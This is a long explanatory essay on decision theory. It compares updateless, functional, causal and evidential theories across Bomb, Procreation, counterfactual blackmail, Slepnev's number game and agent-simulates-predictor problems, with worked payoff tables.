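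Who is right depends on whether the father's theory is held fixed when the son's varies. If the father follows FDT whatever his son follows, which fits Schwarz's description, he has a son either way. A son who follows CDT is then happy, while a son who follows FDT is miserable because he gives up a good life to influence his father's choice, which his own disposition does not affect. If the father instead follows whatever theory his son follows, CDT fathers have no sons, and the only sons who exist are miserable followers of FDT, who would still rather exist than not.

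Schwarz makes a similar diagnosis, noting that FDT evaluates an act by supposing that FDT in general recommends it, which goes beyond the consequences of the agent's own dispositions. This limits what Procreation can show about updatelessness. The son's rule has no physical effect on his father, so the updateless version of CDT described earlier recommends staying childless. The problem comes from treating one's choice as the output of an algorithm wherever it runs, which an agent can avoid while still evaluating policies from its prior.

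### The measure of doing worse

MacAskill's argument against taking Left rests on a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. If an agent is certain of its situation and of what each action would bring, it should choose the action with the highest utility. The agent in Bomb knows that Left holds a bomb and that Right costs $100. Since it prefers losing $100 to burning to death, it should take Right, and a theory that recommends Left is mistaken. MacAskill expects the objection that a careful reasoner is never completely certain of anything, and replies that a similar principle for near-certainty would work just as well.

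A defender of UDT can accept every fact in this argument and reject the principle. The two sides are using different measures of how well an agent does. Ex post, an agent does worse if, given everything it knows about its situation, another available action would have given it more of what it values. Ex ante, it does worse if another policy has a higher expected utility under its prior. An updateless agent never does worse ex ante, but it can do worse ex post. An agent that always updates has the opposite record. The cases so far compare as follows:

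| Case | Loss ex post | How often agents with the updateless policy incur it | Gain ex ante |
|---|---|---|---|
| counterfactual mugging | $100 | half the time | $4,950 |
| transparent Newcomb (99% accuracy) | $1,000 | 99% of the time | $979,010 |
| Bomb (life worth $10 million) | $9,999,900 | once in a trillion trillion | almost $100 |

Schwarz proposes a third measure: how well a theory's followers do across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about. By this standard CDT's followers usually do better, since an agent who already sees two full boxes gets more by taking both. He admits that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population, partly because they face different choices. For example, people who are known to refuse blackmailers receive fewer threats. But he doesn't think such averages are the right test of a theory, and he concedes that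 he can't prove this to someone who disagrees.

Schwarz's *Why ain'cha rich?* discusses the argument that one-boxers must be choosing well because they end up rich. Two-boxers usually answer that one-boxers get more money because the predictor gave them a better pair of options, not because they make better choices. Heighn makes the same complaint about Procreation in defense of FDT. Anyone who accepts that defense of FDT needs a reason to reject the two-boxers' defense of CDT.

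Yudkowsky and Soares had tried to give such a reason by restricting their claim to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in that problem. MacAskill replies that they cannot say precisely which problems are fair. Schwarz adds that a CDT agent would call even the original Newcomb problem unfair, since the payoff depends on what is already in the opaque box. MacAskill also says that their paper makes several different claims, including that FDT agents get more over their lives, that they get more if they face a problem repeatedly, and that they get more in expectation. The best theory for an agent to follow over its life depends on the world it lives in, and MacAskill gives the example that if people burned followers of FDT at the stake, he would hope that his child followed a different theory.

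Demski answered that UDT clearly requires an agent to maximize expected utility under the prior for the problem, even if the FDT paper left the standard vague. MacAskill thought this standard absurd. Suppose a person expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but has since tasted both and prefers hummus. He argued that avocado is the better choice under the prior. Demski pointed out that this confuses a fixed action with a policy. "Choose whichever you turn out to like" has a higher expected utility under the prior than "choose avocado", so an updateless agent eats the hummus.

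### When the predictor reads an outward sign

FDT recommends Left only because the predictor simulated the agent. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* compares the predictor to someone who computes the same function as a calculator by working out that it will answer 76 to 34 + 42.

MacAskill objects that most ways of predicting people don't involve running their decision procedures. Perhaps Scots tend to take one box in Newcomb's problem and the English tend to take two, and the predictor goes by nationality. Or perhaps she painted a box green because she knows green is the agent's favourite colour. Any accuracy better than chance can create a Newcomb problem. But because she isn't running the agent's procedure, FDT treats her success as a mere correlation and recommends taking both boxes. MacAskill thinks this undermines the theory's motivation, because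 the appeal of one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor makes her predictions.

FDT's recommendation can also flip abruptly. Suppose a physical condition makes people take one box and also mechanically causes money to appear in it. FDT recommends taking both boxes. If instead an observer notices the condition, infers that the person will take one box, and puts the money in, FDT apparently recommends taking only one. Many cases lie between these two, with the observer understanding less and less of what she is doing, and at some point a tiny change must reverse the recommendation.

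Demski accepts some of this. He thinks that taking both boxes may well be right when a predictor uses crude methods, and that dependence can come in degrees. If a childhood story influenced both the agent's choice and the choices of 10% of other Scots, and the agent chose differently, the pattern of choices among Scots would also be somewhat different, though perhaps not enough to change the prediction. He also points out that every theory that maximises expected utility can change its recommendation abruptly. An option worth 0.999 loses to one worth 1, and a small change in their values can reverse the order.

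The numbers in Bomb support him on the switches, but they also show how much depends on the predictor's method. Suppose an agent values its life at $10 million and suspects that the predictor may have relied on an outward sign, in which case there is a 50% chance of a bomb whatever the agent's policy. If the agent's prior probability for this is above about 1 in 50,000, its best policy is to pay the $100. The value of the dangerous policy falls smoothly as the suspicion grows, and the advice changes when it drops below the value of paying. This doesn't answer MacAskill's case, because he stipulates that the predictor used a simulation, but any real agent would doubt a stranger's note far more than that.

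MacAskill's deeper objection is that there may be no fact about whether two physical systems run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever an ordinary one shows none, and omits it wherever the ordinary one shows it. The two calculators compute different functions if the sign means the same thing in that country as it does here, but the same function if it means the opposite. Nothing in the machinery determines which function the foreign calculator computes. Demski regards this as a real challenge, but he thinks we need facts about computation anyway, for instance to say which physical systems can suffer. An agent can avoid the question by considering only whether a different rule would have physically led to a different prediction.

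### Making bad outcomes inconsistent

Soares defends FDT by asking what happens to a problem when a particular kind of agent is put into it. He does this in *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), an exchange with an anonymous correspondent published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

Soares's example has no predictor. An agent can take $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will strike its brain and make it do the opposite of what it would normally do, after which it will need a $1,000 hospital check. The agent knows that it takes the $100 if and only if a ray has struck it. An EDT agent reasons that taking the $100 would leave it $900 worse off, so it takes the $1, and the description of the problem remains true. A CDT or FDT agent takes the $100 without being struck, which makes the description false. Whether the problem is consistent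 therefore depends on which decision theory the agent follows. Soares thinks a decision procedure is meant to make bad outcomes impossible, or at least very unlikely.

The same reasoning applies to Bomb if the predictor never errs. Before she fills the boxes, she considers what the agent would do if it saw a bomb in Left. If the agent would still take Left, putting a bomb there would make her prediction wrong, so she leaves the box empty. Soares says in the exchange that MIRI published that "forcing the contradiction never works, but it always would've worked, which is sufficient". The agent never actually takes Left with a bomb in it, but the predictor leaves the bomb out because the agent would.

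MacAskill's predictor sometimes errs, however, so the scenario is rare but consistent. Soares holds that such problems work in much the same way when the predictor is right only 99% of the time. Even if that is so, an agent in the remaining 1% faces a real bomb, and its choice makes nothing inconsistent. When a commenter claimed that CDT outperforms FDT only in impossible situations, Schwarz likewise replied that he had meant all his predictors to be fallible. With a fallible predictor, Soares's argument becomes a claim about how often things go badly.

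If a trillion trillion agents with a policy of taking the box even when they see the bomb met this predictor, about one would burn and the others would save $100 each. Demski compares the unlucky one to a gambler who took a bet at a trillion trillion to one in his favour, lost, and now complains that the bet was irrational. But unlike the gambler, the agent looking at the bomb can still back out by taking the other box. Defenders answer that an agent that would back out never had such good odds, because the predictor would have foreseen it. Both points are true, and the dispute is over which of them should guide someone who can already see the bomb.

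Soares's correspondent accepts that FDT is best ex ante, but thinks a person who cares about her own life from now on should do whatever is best given what she knows. Soares replies that she should at least commit now to following FDT in every problem that begins in her future, and that a CDT agent should agree. He says he has made this commitment, along with stronger ones about problems that began in his past, and that he would take only the large box when both boxes are transparent. The commitment a CDT agent would endorse doesn't cover Bomb, because the predictor in Bomb died long ago.

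### Which policy, and which action

Both sides may be right if they are evaluating different things. MacAskill proposes a compromise of this kind, in which we apply expected utility separately to acts, characters, rules and dispositions. He calls the causal version global CDT. On this view, defecting may be the right act in a prisoner's dilemma even though the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates, for example because other people can tell what sort of person one is. Someone who cooperates would then be acting irrationally, but from a disposition that it was rational to have.

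According to Demski, the philosopher Daniel Herrmann similarly thinks that UDT identifies the best policy, while CDT and EDT identify the best action. Cole Wyeth goes further and would divide decision theory into separate fields for actions, policies and agents. *functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* draws a sharper line, limiting decision theory to which decisions are wise and excluding questions about useful dispositions or how to program an AI. A commenter there called this definition tendentious because it settles the dispute before any argument begins.

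The compromise works well for transparent Newcomb, where one can say that the best policy leaves the thousand and the best action takes it, and the difference matters little. In Bomb, "the best policy is to take Left" and "the best action is to take Right" may both be true, but the agent still has to take one box, and its life depends on which. MacAskill would have it take Right. If the agent was born after the predictor died, global CDT may not even endorse the disposition to take Left, since acquiring it now would have no effect on what she put in the box. *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* keeps the choice of Left in a version of Bomb but treats it as cooperation with one's past self, so the agent must still decide how much that cooperation is worth.

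In 2026 Demski argued against separating the two questions. He thinks philosophers who separate them have too thin a notion of a decision problem. They describe what he calls a decision-point, which is an agent's beliefs and values at one moment and the actions open to it. He defines a decision problem as something that takes any decision procedure and determines what world results. The problem can query the procedure at several decision-points. In Bomb, it does so once for the prediction and again if the agent has to choose. The problem has no access to the procedure's source code, so an agent can be rewarded or punished only for how it would choose, not for the theory it follows.

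In the smoking lesion problem, a genetic lesion tends to cause both smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. CDT agents who enjoy smoking will smoke. But if everyone in the population is such an agent, they all smoke whether or not they have the lesion, so smoking is no longer correlated with cancer. Telling a CDT agent that the correlation applies to it would give it false information. The case is coherent as a decision-point, but no one can put CDT agents into it as described. Demski therefore wants to judge procedures only on problems where the beliefs they receive match the facts. He calls this requirement calibration and offers two versions of it.

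### Two kinds of calibration

In an observation-calibrated problem, each consultation of the procedure comes with an observation o. The agent's probabilities must match the true ones given that observation:

P_agent(w) = P(w | o)

Here P(w) is the probability that the problem produces world w when the problem contains this procedure. The condition does not apply if o has probability zero. It also allows a predictor to consult the procedure about an observation that never occurs in the actual world.

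Subjective-state calibration is stricter about such hypothetical consultations. It considers the agent's whole state of belief, s, and counts every time the problem puts the procedure in that state, including inside a prediction:

P_agent(w) = P(w | s occurs somewhere in the run)

A predictor who imagines the agent seeing a bomb must therefore imagine an agent that knows it might be imaginary. What looks like a bomb is then only evidence of one. For the version of Bomb in which the simulated agent also sees the bomb, the two conditions require very different beliefs. This is the probability that an agent looking at what seems to be a bomb should give to there really being one:

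| Agent's policy | Observation calibration | Subjective-state calibration |
|---|---|---|
| take Left anyway | 1 | 1 in a trillion trillion |
| pay for Right | 1 | almost 1 |

Under observation calibration, the predictor consults an agent that is certain there is a bomb. An updateful agent takes Right, so the predictor nearly always plants a bomb and the agent nearly always pays $100. An updateless agent takes Left and nearly always pays nothing. UDT does better on average over many runs, and an agent has to disregard its certainty about the bomb to match it.

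Under subjective-state calibration, updating does no harm. An agent that would take Left reaches this state in every run, because the predictor always simulates it, but there is a real bomb in only one run in a trillion trillion. An EDT agent can therefore condition on everything it sees and still prefer Left. If further evidence makes it rightly certain that the bomb is real, it is no longer in the same state as the simulated agent, so its response in the new state doesn't influence the prediction and it can safely pay for Right.

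Demski leans towards observation calibration because it seems more general. Mathematically, one can treat almost any change of belief as ordinary conditioning in a larger space of possibilities, so one can redescribe nearly every subjective-state-calibrated problem as an observation-calibrated one. The reverse redescription seems to require limits on what predictors may imagine. Oddly, subjective-state calibration also lets a predictor change what the agent ought to believe just by imagining the agent in front of a bomb, even if the predictor then ignores the result. But Demski thinks he could come to see the two conditions as equally expressive.

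The compromise fails if one accepts observation calibration and judges procedures by their average results. A procedure only chooses actions at decision-points, and the one that chooses Left gets the better average. MacAskill can still refuse to judge by averages, since an average over runs is an ex ante measure. He can also side with David Lewis, who thought a decision theory should advise partly rational agents too, including those who do not know themselves well. Demski replies that someone designing an agent would not build in such ignorance on purpose.

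In another argument, which does not depend on averages, Demski treats an agent as a collection of decisions that serve a common purpose, much as an animal's heart and teeth serve the same animal. Advice to adopt a policy and then break it sets the agent's decisions against one another. This counts against approving of both the policy and the breach, but it doesn't establish that the agent should keep to the policy. Demski allows that an agent might care only about what happens in the world it is actually in, and in his later theory, Geometric UDT, such an agent may update without any conflict of purpose.

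UDT also has a drawback on Demski's own account. EDT needs only the beliefs, values and options that an agent has at a decision-point, and CDT also requires information about what causes what. UDT needs a prior as well, which a decision problem in his sense does not supply. In Bomb, the predictor's error rate makes the prior easy to write down. Outside a thought experiment, an agent that found a bomb and a note would have to work out how likely it had been, before the agent saw anything, that such a predictor would take an interest in it.

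## Refusing a blackmailer who may not have predicted the refusal

Bomb needs a predictor who almost never makes a mistake. Blackmail raises the same dispute with a more familiar predictor, because a blackmailer has to guess who will pay. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz imagines that Stormy has found out about an indiscretion of Donald's. If Donald refuses to pay and exposes her as a blackmailer, his secret comes out too, and both of them suffer. He would rather pay hush money, and Stormy knows this, so she threatens him. She would have left him alone if she had expected him to expose them both.

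*Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* defines blackmail relative to a default, the outcome if the blackmailer does nothing. The blackmailer's decision leaves the target with two options. Both are worse for the target than the default, and one is better for the blackmailer. In ordinary bargaining, the default is worse for the target than the offer. An agent that wants to refuse threats but still trade has to tell the two apart, even though the default is no longer available by the time it hears the offer.

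### Why an agent that updates pays

Soares and Fallenstein describe a case they call counterfactual blackmail. An artificial agent has grown rich on the stock market. A researcher gets hold of its source code and can predict its actions perfectly. The researcher also has a virus that would crash the market and cost each of them at least $150 million. Once released, the virus stays inactive for a day, and only a payment of $100 million from the agent will stop it. The researcher is very cautious and will release the virus only if the agent is almost sure to pay.

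Once a CDT agent learns that the virus is out, it can no longer prevent the release. Paying will cost it $100 million and refusing at least $150 million, so it pays. An EDT agent has also conditioned on the release, so it makes the same comparison and pays too. The researcher can predict this and therefore releases the virus.

An updateless agent compares its policies as they looked before the researcher acted. If its policy is to pay, the researcher releases the virus and the agent loses $100 million, but if its policy is to refuse, the researcher doesn't and the agent loses nothing. So it adopts the policy of refusing and never has to carry it out. Schwarz complains that in such cases FDT judges an act only by situations in which nobody performs it. This is less of a problem for a theory that evaluates policies, since an agent can have a policy of refusing without ever refusing anyone.

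The cutoff that limits a self-rewriting CDT agent also matters in retro blackmail, a variant in which the agent can rewrite itself only after the researcher has obtained its code. The researcher predicts the agent's behavior from that original code, including any rewrite, so a foreseeable rewrite would still prevent the threat. But a CDT agent treats its own choice as independent of the choice made by the agent in the researcher's model. If it is sure that the modelled agent would decline the rewrite, it expects the researcher to release the virus whatever it does. Rewriting itself to refuse would then raise its loss from $100 million to $150 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that such an agent would pay $49 million to avoid the rewrite. They add that an updateless version of CDT also pays the retro blackmailer, for the same reason that it defects against its twin.

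### How many threats a refuser can afford

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) considers a blackmailer with a program that will publish a secret about herself and the agent, costing each of them $1,000,000. Once she has started it, only a payment of $1,000 from the agent can stop it. She starts it only if she predicts that the agent will pay, but her predictions are sometimes wrong.

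Suppose she wrongly expects a refuser to pay 0.09% of the time. A policy of paying costs $1,000 for certain, while a policy of refusing costs 0.0009 × $1,000,000, or $900 on average. An FDT agent therefore refuses, even when it is holding her letter and knows that she has made a mistake. If her error rate is 0.11%, refusing costs $1,100 on average and the agent pays. (The paper prints the second rate as 0.011%, which must be a slip, because refusing would then cost only $110.)

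The same calculation works for a population of blackmailers. Let d be the demand, D the harm they threaten, and f the share of them who threaten whatever they predict. Suppose that refusal deters all the others and that a payer receives every threat. Paying then costs d and refusing costs f × D on average, so refusing is better only when

f × D < d

If the demand is $100 and the harm is $1,000, f must be below 10%. The table shows what an agent gains and loses by switching from a policy of paying to one of refusing:

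| Share who threaten anyway | Saved on threats that never come | Extra loss on threats that still come | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $99 | $9 | $90 |
| 5% | $95 | $45 | $50 |
| 10% | $90 | $90 | $0 |
| 20% | $80 | $180 | −$100 |
| 50% | $50 | $450 | −$400 |

Refusing saves money when blackmailers predict the refusal and so don't make the threat. The extra losses come from those who blackmail anyway, each of whom costs someone who refuses $900 more than someone who pays.

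The break-even share is d/D, so refusing a large demand is easier to justify than refusing a small one. In counterfactual blackmail the share is two thirds. A blackmailer who threatens $1,000 of harm but asks for only $10 lowers it to 1%. In an extreme case of Schwarz's, the agent can escape ruin by paying $1 once. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, an updateless agent refuses only if fewer than one in a million of the blackmailers it might face would threaten a refuser. Refusal may seem mad here partly because nobody can predict people that well. This doesn't answer Schwarz, though, because he stipulates that the blackmailer is extremely reliable.

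Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* says that such theories "resist simple forms of blackmail". The qualifier "simple" is needed because an updateless agent pays whenever its prior puts f above the break-even share.

### What it takes to have been modelled

An agent saves money by being a refuser only if the blackmailer forecasts its policy and acts differently because of the forecast. Someone who emails the same threat to a million addresses has not forecast any recipient's policy. A spiteful former partner may know that his target will refuse but threaten her anyway because he would enjoy publishing her secret, so her policy does not affect whether he threatens her. Both blackmailers count towards f.

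The forecast also has to depend on what the agent would really do. A commenter on Schwarz's post suggested that it is useful to be thought irrational, but not to be irrational. This is good advice if Stormy judges Donald by his reputation, since he can become known for refusing and quietly pay if a threat comes. But the bluff fails against someone who can see how he would respond. Schwarz agreed that appearing irrational is useful, but said there is also a sense in which it would be better for the agent to be irrational, and to have always been so, because a good predictor would have noticed.

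Blackmailers who try to predict the agent may misread it. Suppose 5% threaten regardless of what they predict, and the other 95% mistake a refuser for a payer one time in 20. A refuser then receives threats from 9.75% of them and loses $97.50 on average, slightly less than the $100 a payer loses. If the 95% make this mistake one time in ten, the refuser loses $145 on average, and paying would have been better. If half of all potential blackmailers never threaten even a payer, a payer loses only $50 on average, and refusing is better only if fewer than 5% would threaten a refuser.

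Sometimes the forecast affects whether a letter arrives but has no effect on the harm. In Soares and Fallenstein's evidential blackmail problem, an agent has invested in a company with a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost the agent $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether there is a scandal and predicts how the agent would respond to a letter asking for $100 million. The researcher sends the letter only if there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent would refuse. The letter explains all this.

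An EDT agent that receives the letter pays. If it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, and if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. Yet paying does nothing to prevent a scandal. The policies compare as follows:

| Policy | Average loss from scandals | Average payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| pay on receiving the letter | $0.6 million | $99.6 million | $100.2 million |
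| refuse on receiving the letter | $0.6 million | $0 | $0.6 million |

An updateless agent refuses because a refuser never gets the letter when there is no scandal. A CDT agent also refuses, because paying can't affect whether there is a scandal. An agent can therefore avoid exploitation here while still updating, but in counterfactual blackmail CDT pays.

### Blackmailers who decide not to look

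A blackmailer who expects a refusal can still commit himself to the threat without considering how the target will respond. *The Blackmail Equation* describes a Baron who threatens to reveal his affair with a Countess, although this would devastate him too. If he can credibly commit himself, his own loss doesn't matter, because a Countess who makes her best choice after the commitment will pay and he will never have to carry out the threat. He could also commit himself to burning down his palace if she refuses, and he would still lose nothing.

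The Baron's commitment works against a Countess who pays once he has made it. If she would refuse even then, and he checks her policy before committing, he has no reason to make the threat. If he commits without checking, her policy can't deter him, and her refusal badly harms them both. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, Anthony DiGiovanni (2023) makes a similar objection to the idea that an agent can settle a bargain by committing to a fair policy. Committing to a fair policy works if the other side chooses its best response to that policy. But the agent has avoided making its own policy depend on the other side's, and the other side may do the same for the same reason. Each side then has a reason to commit first.

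An agent that refuses blackmailers who looked and pays those who didn't gives blackmailers a reason to stop looking. Suppose the agent can tell the two groups apart, and 5% of blackmailers are incapable of looking. With a demand of $100 and a harm of $1,000, refusing everyone costs $50 on average, while paying only the 5% costs $5. But if more than half of all blackmailers end up in the group that gets paid, the exception costs more than $50 and the agent would have done better to refuse everyone. So f can change with the agent's policy, because blackmailers choose their methods according to what their targets reward.

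Threatening people blindly can also be expensive. Suppose carrying out a threat costs the blackmailer $1,000, as much as it costs the target. He gains $100 from each payer and loses $1,000 on each refuser, so he profits only if more than about 91% of his targets pay. A modest number of refusers could therefore protect everybody. But a single refuser hardly changes the blackmailer's prospects, unless many other people reason the same way and refuse too.

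An agent that faces a predictor can get a similar effect by leaving its answer to chance. If it pays 90% of the time, a blackmailer who can predict these odds but not the outcome expects to gain $90 and lose $100, so he stays away. The agent then loses an average of $190 to each blackmailer who threatens it anyway, compared with $1,000 if it always refuses. With these figures, the mixed policy is better than always paying as long as f is below about 53%. The policy depends on the blackmailer being bound to carry out his threat and losing by it, because otherwise he would expect to profit from threatening an agent that usually pays.

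### Anger and pride

People who anger easily can deter threats without knowing any decision theory. A man who spends $1,000 to avoid handing $100 to someone who has threatened him ends up $900 worse off than if he had handed it over. But people who know his temper threaten him less, so he may be better off over his life than a calmer man. If nobody expects his anger, he loses the money without having deterred any threats.

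Schwarz takes this to show that deterrence doesn't require a new decision theory. If Donald is too proud to submit and would rather see both himself and Stormy harmed, CDT itself tells him to refuse. With a demand of $100 and a harm of $1,000, his pride has to be worth at least $900 to him. Schwarz says that CDT agents with a vengeful streak, like FDT agents, would rarely be blackmailed.

The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2015) also considers changing what the agent wants. He first argues that if an agent can adopt a policy of refusing but can also drop it, the agent will benefit from dropping it once the blackmail has begun, so blackmailers can exploit the agent again. He then models a commitment as a change in the agent's utility function, so that the agent values keeping it.

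A proud agent and an updateless agent may look the same to a blackmailer, but they respond differently to a change in f. If half of all blackmailers ignore his pride, a proud man still refuses them and loses $500 on average, while a payer would lose $100. An updateless agent whose prior reflects this would pay. If the proud man values his pride, he gets something he wanted for the extra $400 he loses on average, though that is a lot of money. If he cares only about money and refuses because his temper takes over, he is worse off by his own values, and he might wish he didn't have that disposition.

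Anger also resembles an early commitment, as though part of a person had settled how to respond to certain insults and still influenced their behavior, but could no longer learn from new arguments. This makes the threat credible, but the person may have made the commitment before they could think of anything better. A man who learned to lose his temper at insults in a village where everyone knew him may keep doing so in a city full of strangers, who can't be deterred by a temper they have never heard of. An updateless agent could have planned to behave differently in the two places, provided it had foreseen both.

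### After deterrence has failed

Schwarz's sharpest objection concerns an agent that is already holding the blackmailer's letter. In his $1 case, the agent is certain it will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing can't deter anyone else. The blackmailer is very reliable but has made a mistake this time. Schwarz thinks the agent should obviously pay. He writes, "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table". Refusing now would ruin the agent without helping anyone it cares about.

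A defender of refusal can argue that making an exception for this situation amounts to a policy of paying. There is nothing to refuse until a threat arrives, so an agent that follows the policy "refuse, unless a threat actually arrives" will pay whenever it is threatened, and a blackmailer who can predict the agent will treat it as a payer. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an FDT agent holding the letter wouldn't want to switch to CDT even briefly, because an agent whose algorithm made that switch would attract more blackmail.

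This reply explains why an agent can't keep the deterrent and also plan to give in. Schwarz can accept that, since he grants that known refusers receive fewer threats. But he denies that the threats an agent never receives affect how it should respond to this one. A comment on his post quotes an FDT defender's answer that the person reading the letter may be only a hypothetical version in the blackmailer's forecast, and that the decision whether to pay determines whether that person is real or hypothetical. Schwarz replies that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical. As in the mugging, the argument is stronger if the predictor runs an exact copy of the agent, but a blackmailer like Stormy merely knows Donald well.

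Outside Schwarz's example, people can seldom be sure they will never face another blackmailer. Suppose news of a refusal would spare someone ten later demands of $100 that they would otherwise have paid. Refusing costs them $900 more than paying now but saves them $1,000 later, so refusing is also the better choice under CDT. Many of the refusals people admire may be of this kind, and those cases give little support to refusing when nobody will ever hear of it.

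## Losing a bargain to a weaker player who knows how you reason

In a game that Soares and Fallenstein credit to Vladimir Slepnev (2011), a human beats an updateless agent while knowing almost nothing about it, whereas a blackmailer needs some idea of whether the target will pay. The human and the agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars, and otherwise neither receives anything. The agent follows UDT and can simulate the human perfectly.

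The human has only heard that UDT agents are very good at predicting people. She reasons that if she writes 9, the agent will predict this and write 1, because any other number would earn it nothing. So she writes 9, the agent writes 1, and she gets $9.

An even split would have given them $5 each, so the agent ends up $4 short because it is good at predicting her. If it couldn't simulate her, it might guess that she would write 5 and so write 5 itself, and then her 9 would earn her nothing. She can safely write 9 only because the agent will predict it and write 1. Soares and Fallenstein think it unsatisfactory that an agent can lose by being better at prediction.

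### What the human has to know

*Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* shrinks the game so that the numbers run from 0 to 3 and the real choice is between 1 and 2. Commenters pointed out that this is closer to chicken, in which two drivers head for each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A player who is sure that the other will write 2 should write 1, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma a player who is sure that the other will defect should defect too.

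One commenter thought the human must also be a perfect predictor, since she correctly foresees the agent's answer. The post's author replied that she knows only that the agent predicts well, and that her trick would fail against an agent that didn't. Suppose the agent reads her number correctly with probability p. In the small game, writing 2 earns her 2p dollars on average and writing 1 earns her $1 for certain, so writing 2 is better whenever p is above one half. In Slepnev's game, if an agent that misreads a 9 takes it for a 5, writing 9 earns her 9p dollars on average. This is more than the certain $5 when p is above about 56%, so even a mediocre predictor can lose this way.

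Her predictability works like a binding commitment. A commenter cites the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote that negotiators can gain by visibly giving up some of their options. The game would go the same way if the human wrote 9 in front of an ordinary player and then left the room. Another commenter notes that a car with a rock on the gas pedal would beat any intelligent driver at chicken.

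### Policies for the number game

The agent would have better options if it could choose a policy before knowing the human's number. In the table below, the human knows the agent's policy and writes whichever number earns her the most. To "meet" a number is to write 10 minus that number.

| Agent's policy | Human's best answer | Human gets | Agent gets | Agent gets if she writes 9 regardless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
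| meet any number up to 9 | 9 | $9 | $1 | $1 |
| always write 5 | 5 | $5 | $5 | $0 |
| meet any number up to 5, write 10 against a higher one | 5 | $5 | $5 | $0 |
| the same, but sometimes meet a higher one | 5 | $5 | $5 | about $0.55 |
| always write 9 | 1 | $1 | $9 | $0 |

If the human asks for $5, an agent that refuses greedy numbers does as well as one that always writes 5, and if she asks for only $3, it does better. As long as she knows about the refusals, she never writes more than 5, so the agent never has to refuse and loses no money. The extra $4 comes entirely from her predicting what the agent would do.

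The agent can also randomize its answer to a high number, as it could with a blackmailer. If it answers a 9 with a 1 slightly less than five times in nine, writing 9 earns the human slightly less than $5 on average, so she is better off writing 5. If she writes 9 anyway, the agent still gets $1 in more than half of the games.

If the human can't tell which policy she is facing, her choice depends on q, her probability that the agent will write 1 when she writes 9. Suppose that otherwise it refuses anything above 5. Writing 9 earns her 9q dollars on average and writing 5 earns her $5 either way, so she writes 9 if q is above about 56%. In Slepnev's story q is close to 1, since all she knows is that such agents predict people well. She therefore writes 9 whatever the agent's actual policy is. An agent that secretly refuses numbers above 5 then gets nothing, while one that writes 1 gets $1,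 the most it can get against her.

Refusing therefore earns more than always giving in only if enough people would respond to it. Let r be the share of humans who would find out the agent's policy and adjust to it, and suppose the rest write 9 whatever the policy is. An agent that always gives in gets $1 from everyone. An agent that refuses greedy numbers gets 5r dollars on average, which is more than $1 if r is above 20%. If it sometimes gives in, as in the fourth row, r only has to be above 10%.

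### When the agent computes the prediction

The early formal versions of UDT write 1 even when r is high, though one would expect an updateless agent to refuse greedy numbers in that case, since that policy looks better ex ante. The reason is easiest to see in "agent simulates predictor", a version of Newcomb's problem that Gary Drescher described. The predictor has far less computing power than the agent. It can't run the agent's program, but it can reason about the agent in general terms.

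The agent can run the predictor's program and learn whether the large box is full. Either way, it gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes. The predictor can work out that the agent will do this, so it leaves the large box empty. The agent gets $1,000, but it might have gotten $1 million with a slower computer.

*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* proves a result of this kind for a predictor and an agent that both work by searching for proofs. One uses Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. The other uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which can prove that Peano arithmetic is sound. The agent looks for a proof that one of its actions leads to $1,001,000. If it finds none, it tries $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0, and it acts on the first proof it finds.

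The outcome depends on whether the agent or the predictor has the stronger axioms. Suppose the agent does, but it can examine only proofs up to a certain length, while the predictor can examine every proof in Peano arithmetic. The agent can't compute the prediction, but it can prove that the prediction will be correct. It therefore finds a proof that taking one box leads to $1,000,000, so it takes one box and gets the money.

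Now suppose the predictor has the stronger axioms and the limit on proof length, while the agent can search for as long as it likes. The agent can establish what the predictor did by going through the predictor's program step by step. If the box is full, the agent proves that taking both boxes leads to $1,001,000. If the box is empty, it proves that taking both leads to $1,000. It takes both in either case, and the predictor has a short proof that it will. *Agent simulates predictor using second level oracles* gets the same two results for idealised reasoners with no limit on proof length, so the failure isn't caused by a shortage of time.

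UDT's rule about observations doesn't help here, because the agent deduces the prediction rather than observing it. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, an updateless agent sees the million and still leaves the thousand. In this version, it works out the prediction by calculation and takes both boxes.

Wei Dai's formula has the same weakness in its mathematical intuition module, which supplies probabilities for how the world would run under each policy. If this module is powerful enough to run the predictor, it may return the same prediction for every policy the agent considers. Then no policy gains by changing the prediction, and taking both boxes comes out $1,000 ahead. In the number game, the module predicts that the opponent will play 9 whatever the agent's policy, so the agent's best reply is 1.

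This problem arises only when the agent can work out the prediction without first working out its own choice. Soares and Fallenstein show that a proof-searching UDT agent refuses the retro blackmailer, the researcher who stole an agent's original source code. The researcher runs the agent's algorithm, so the agent finds a proof that if it refuses, there is no blackmail.

### Being updateless about mathematics

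Ordinary probability theory assigns probability 1 to everything that follows from mathematics, including the output of any program whose code and inputs the agent knows. Real reasoners can seldom do this. As Soares and Fallenstein point out, a reasoner may understand logic perfectly and have a program's code, yet not know its output. Uncertainty about facts that follow from mathematics but haven't yet been computed is called logical uncertainty. A person who hasn't calculated the millionth digit of π might give a probability of one half to its being even. After the calculation this becomes 0 or 1, so the person has updated without observing anything new in the world.

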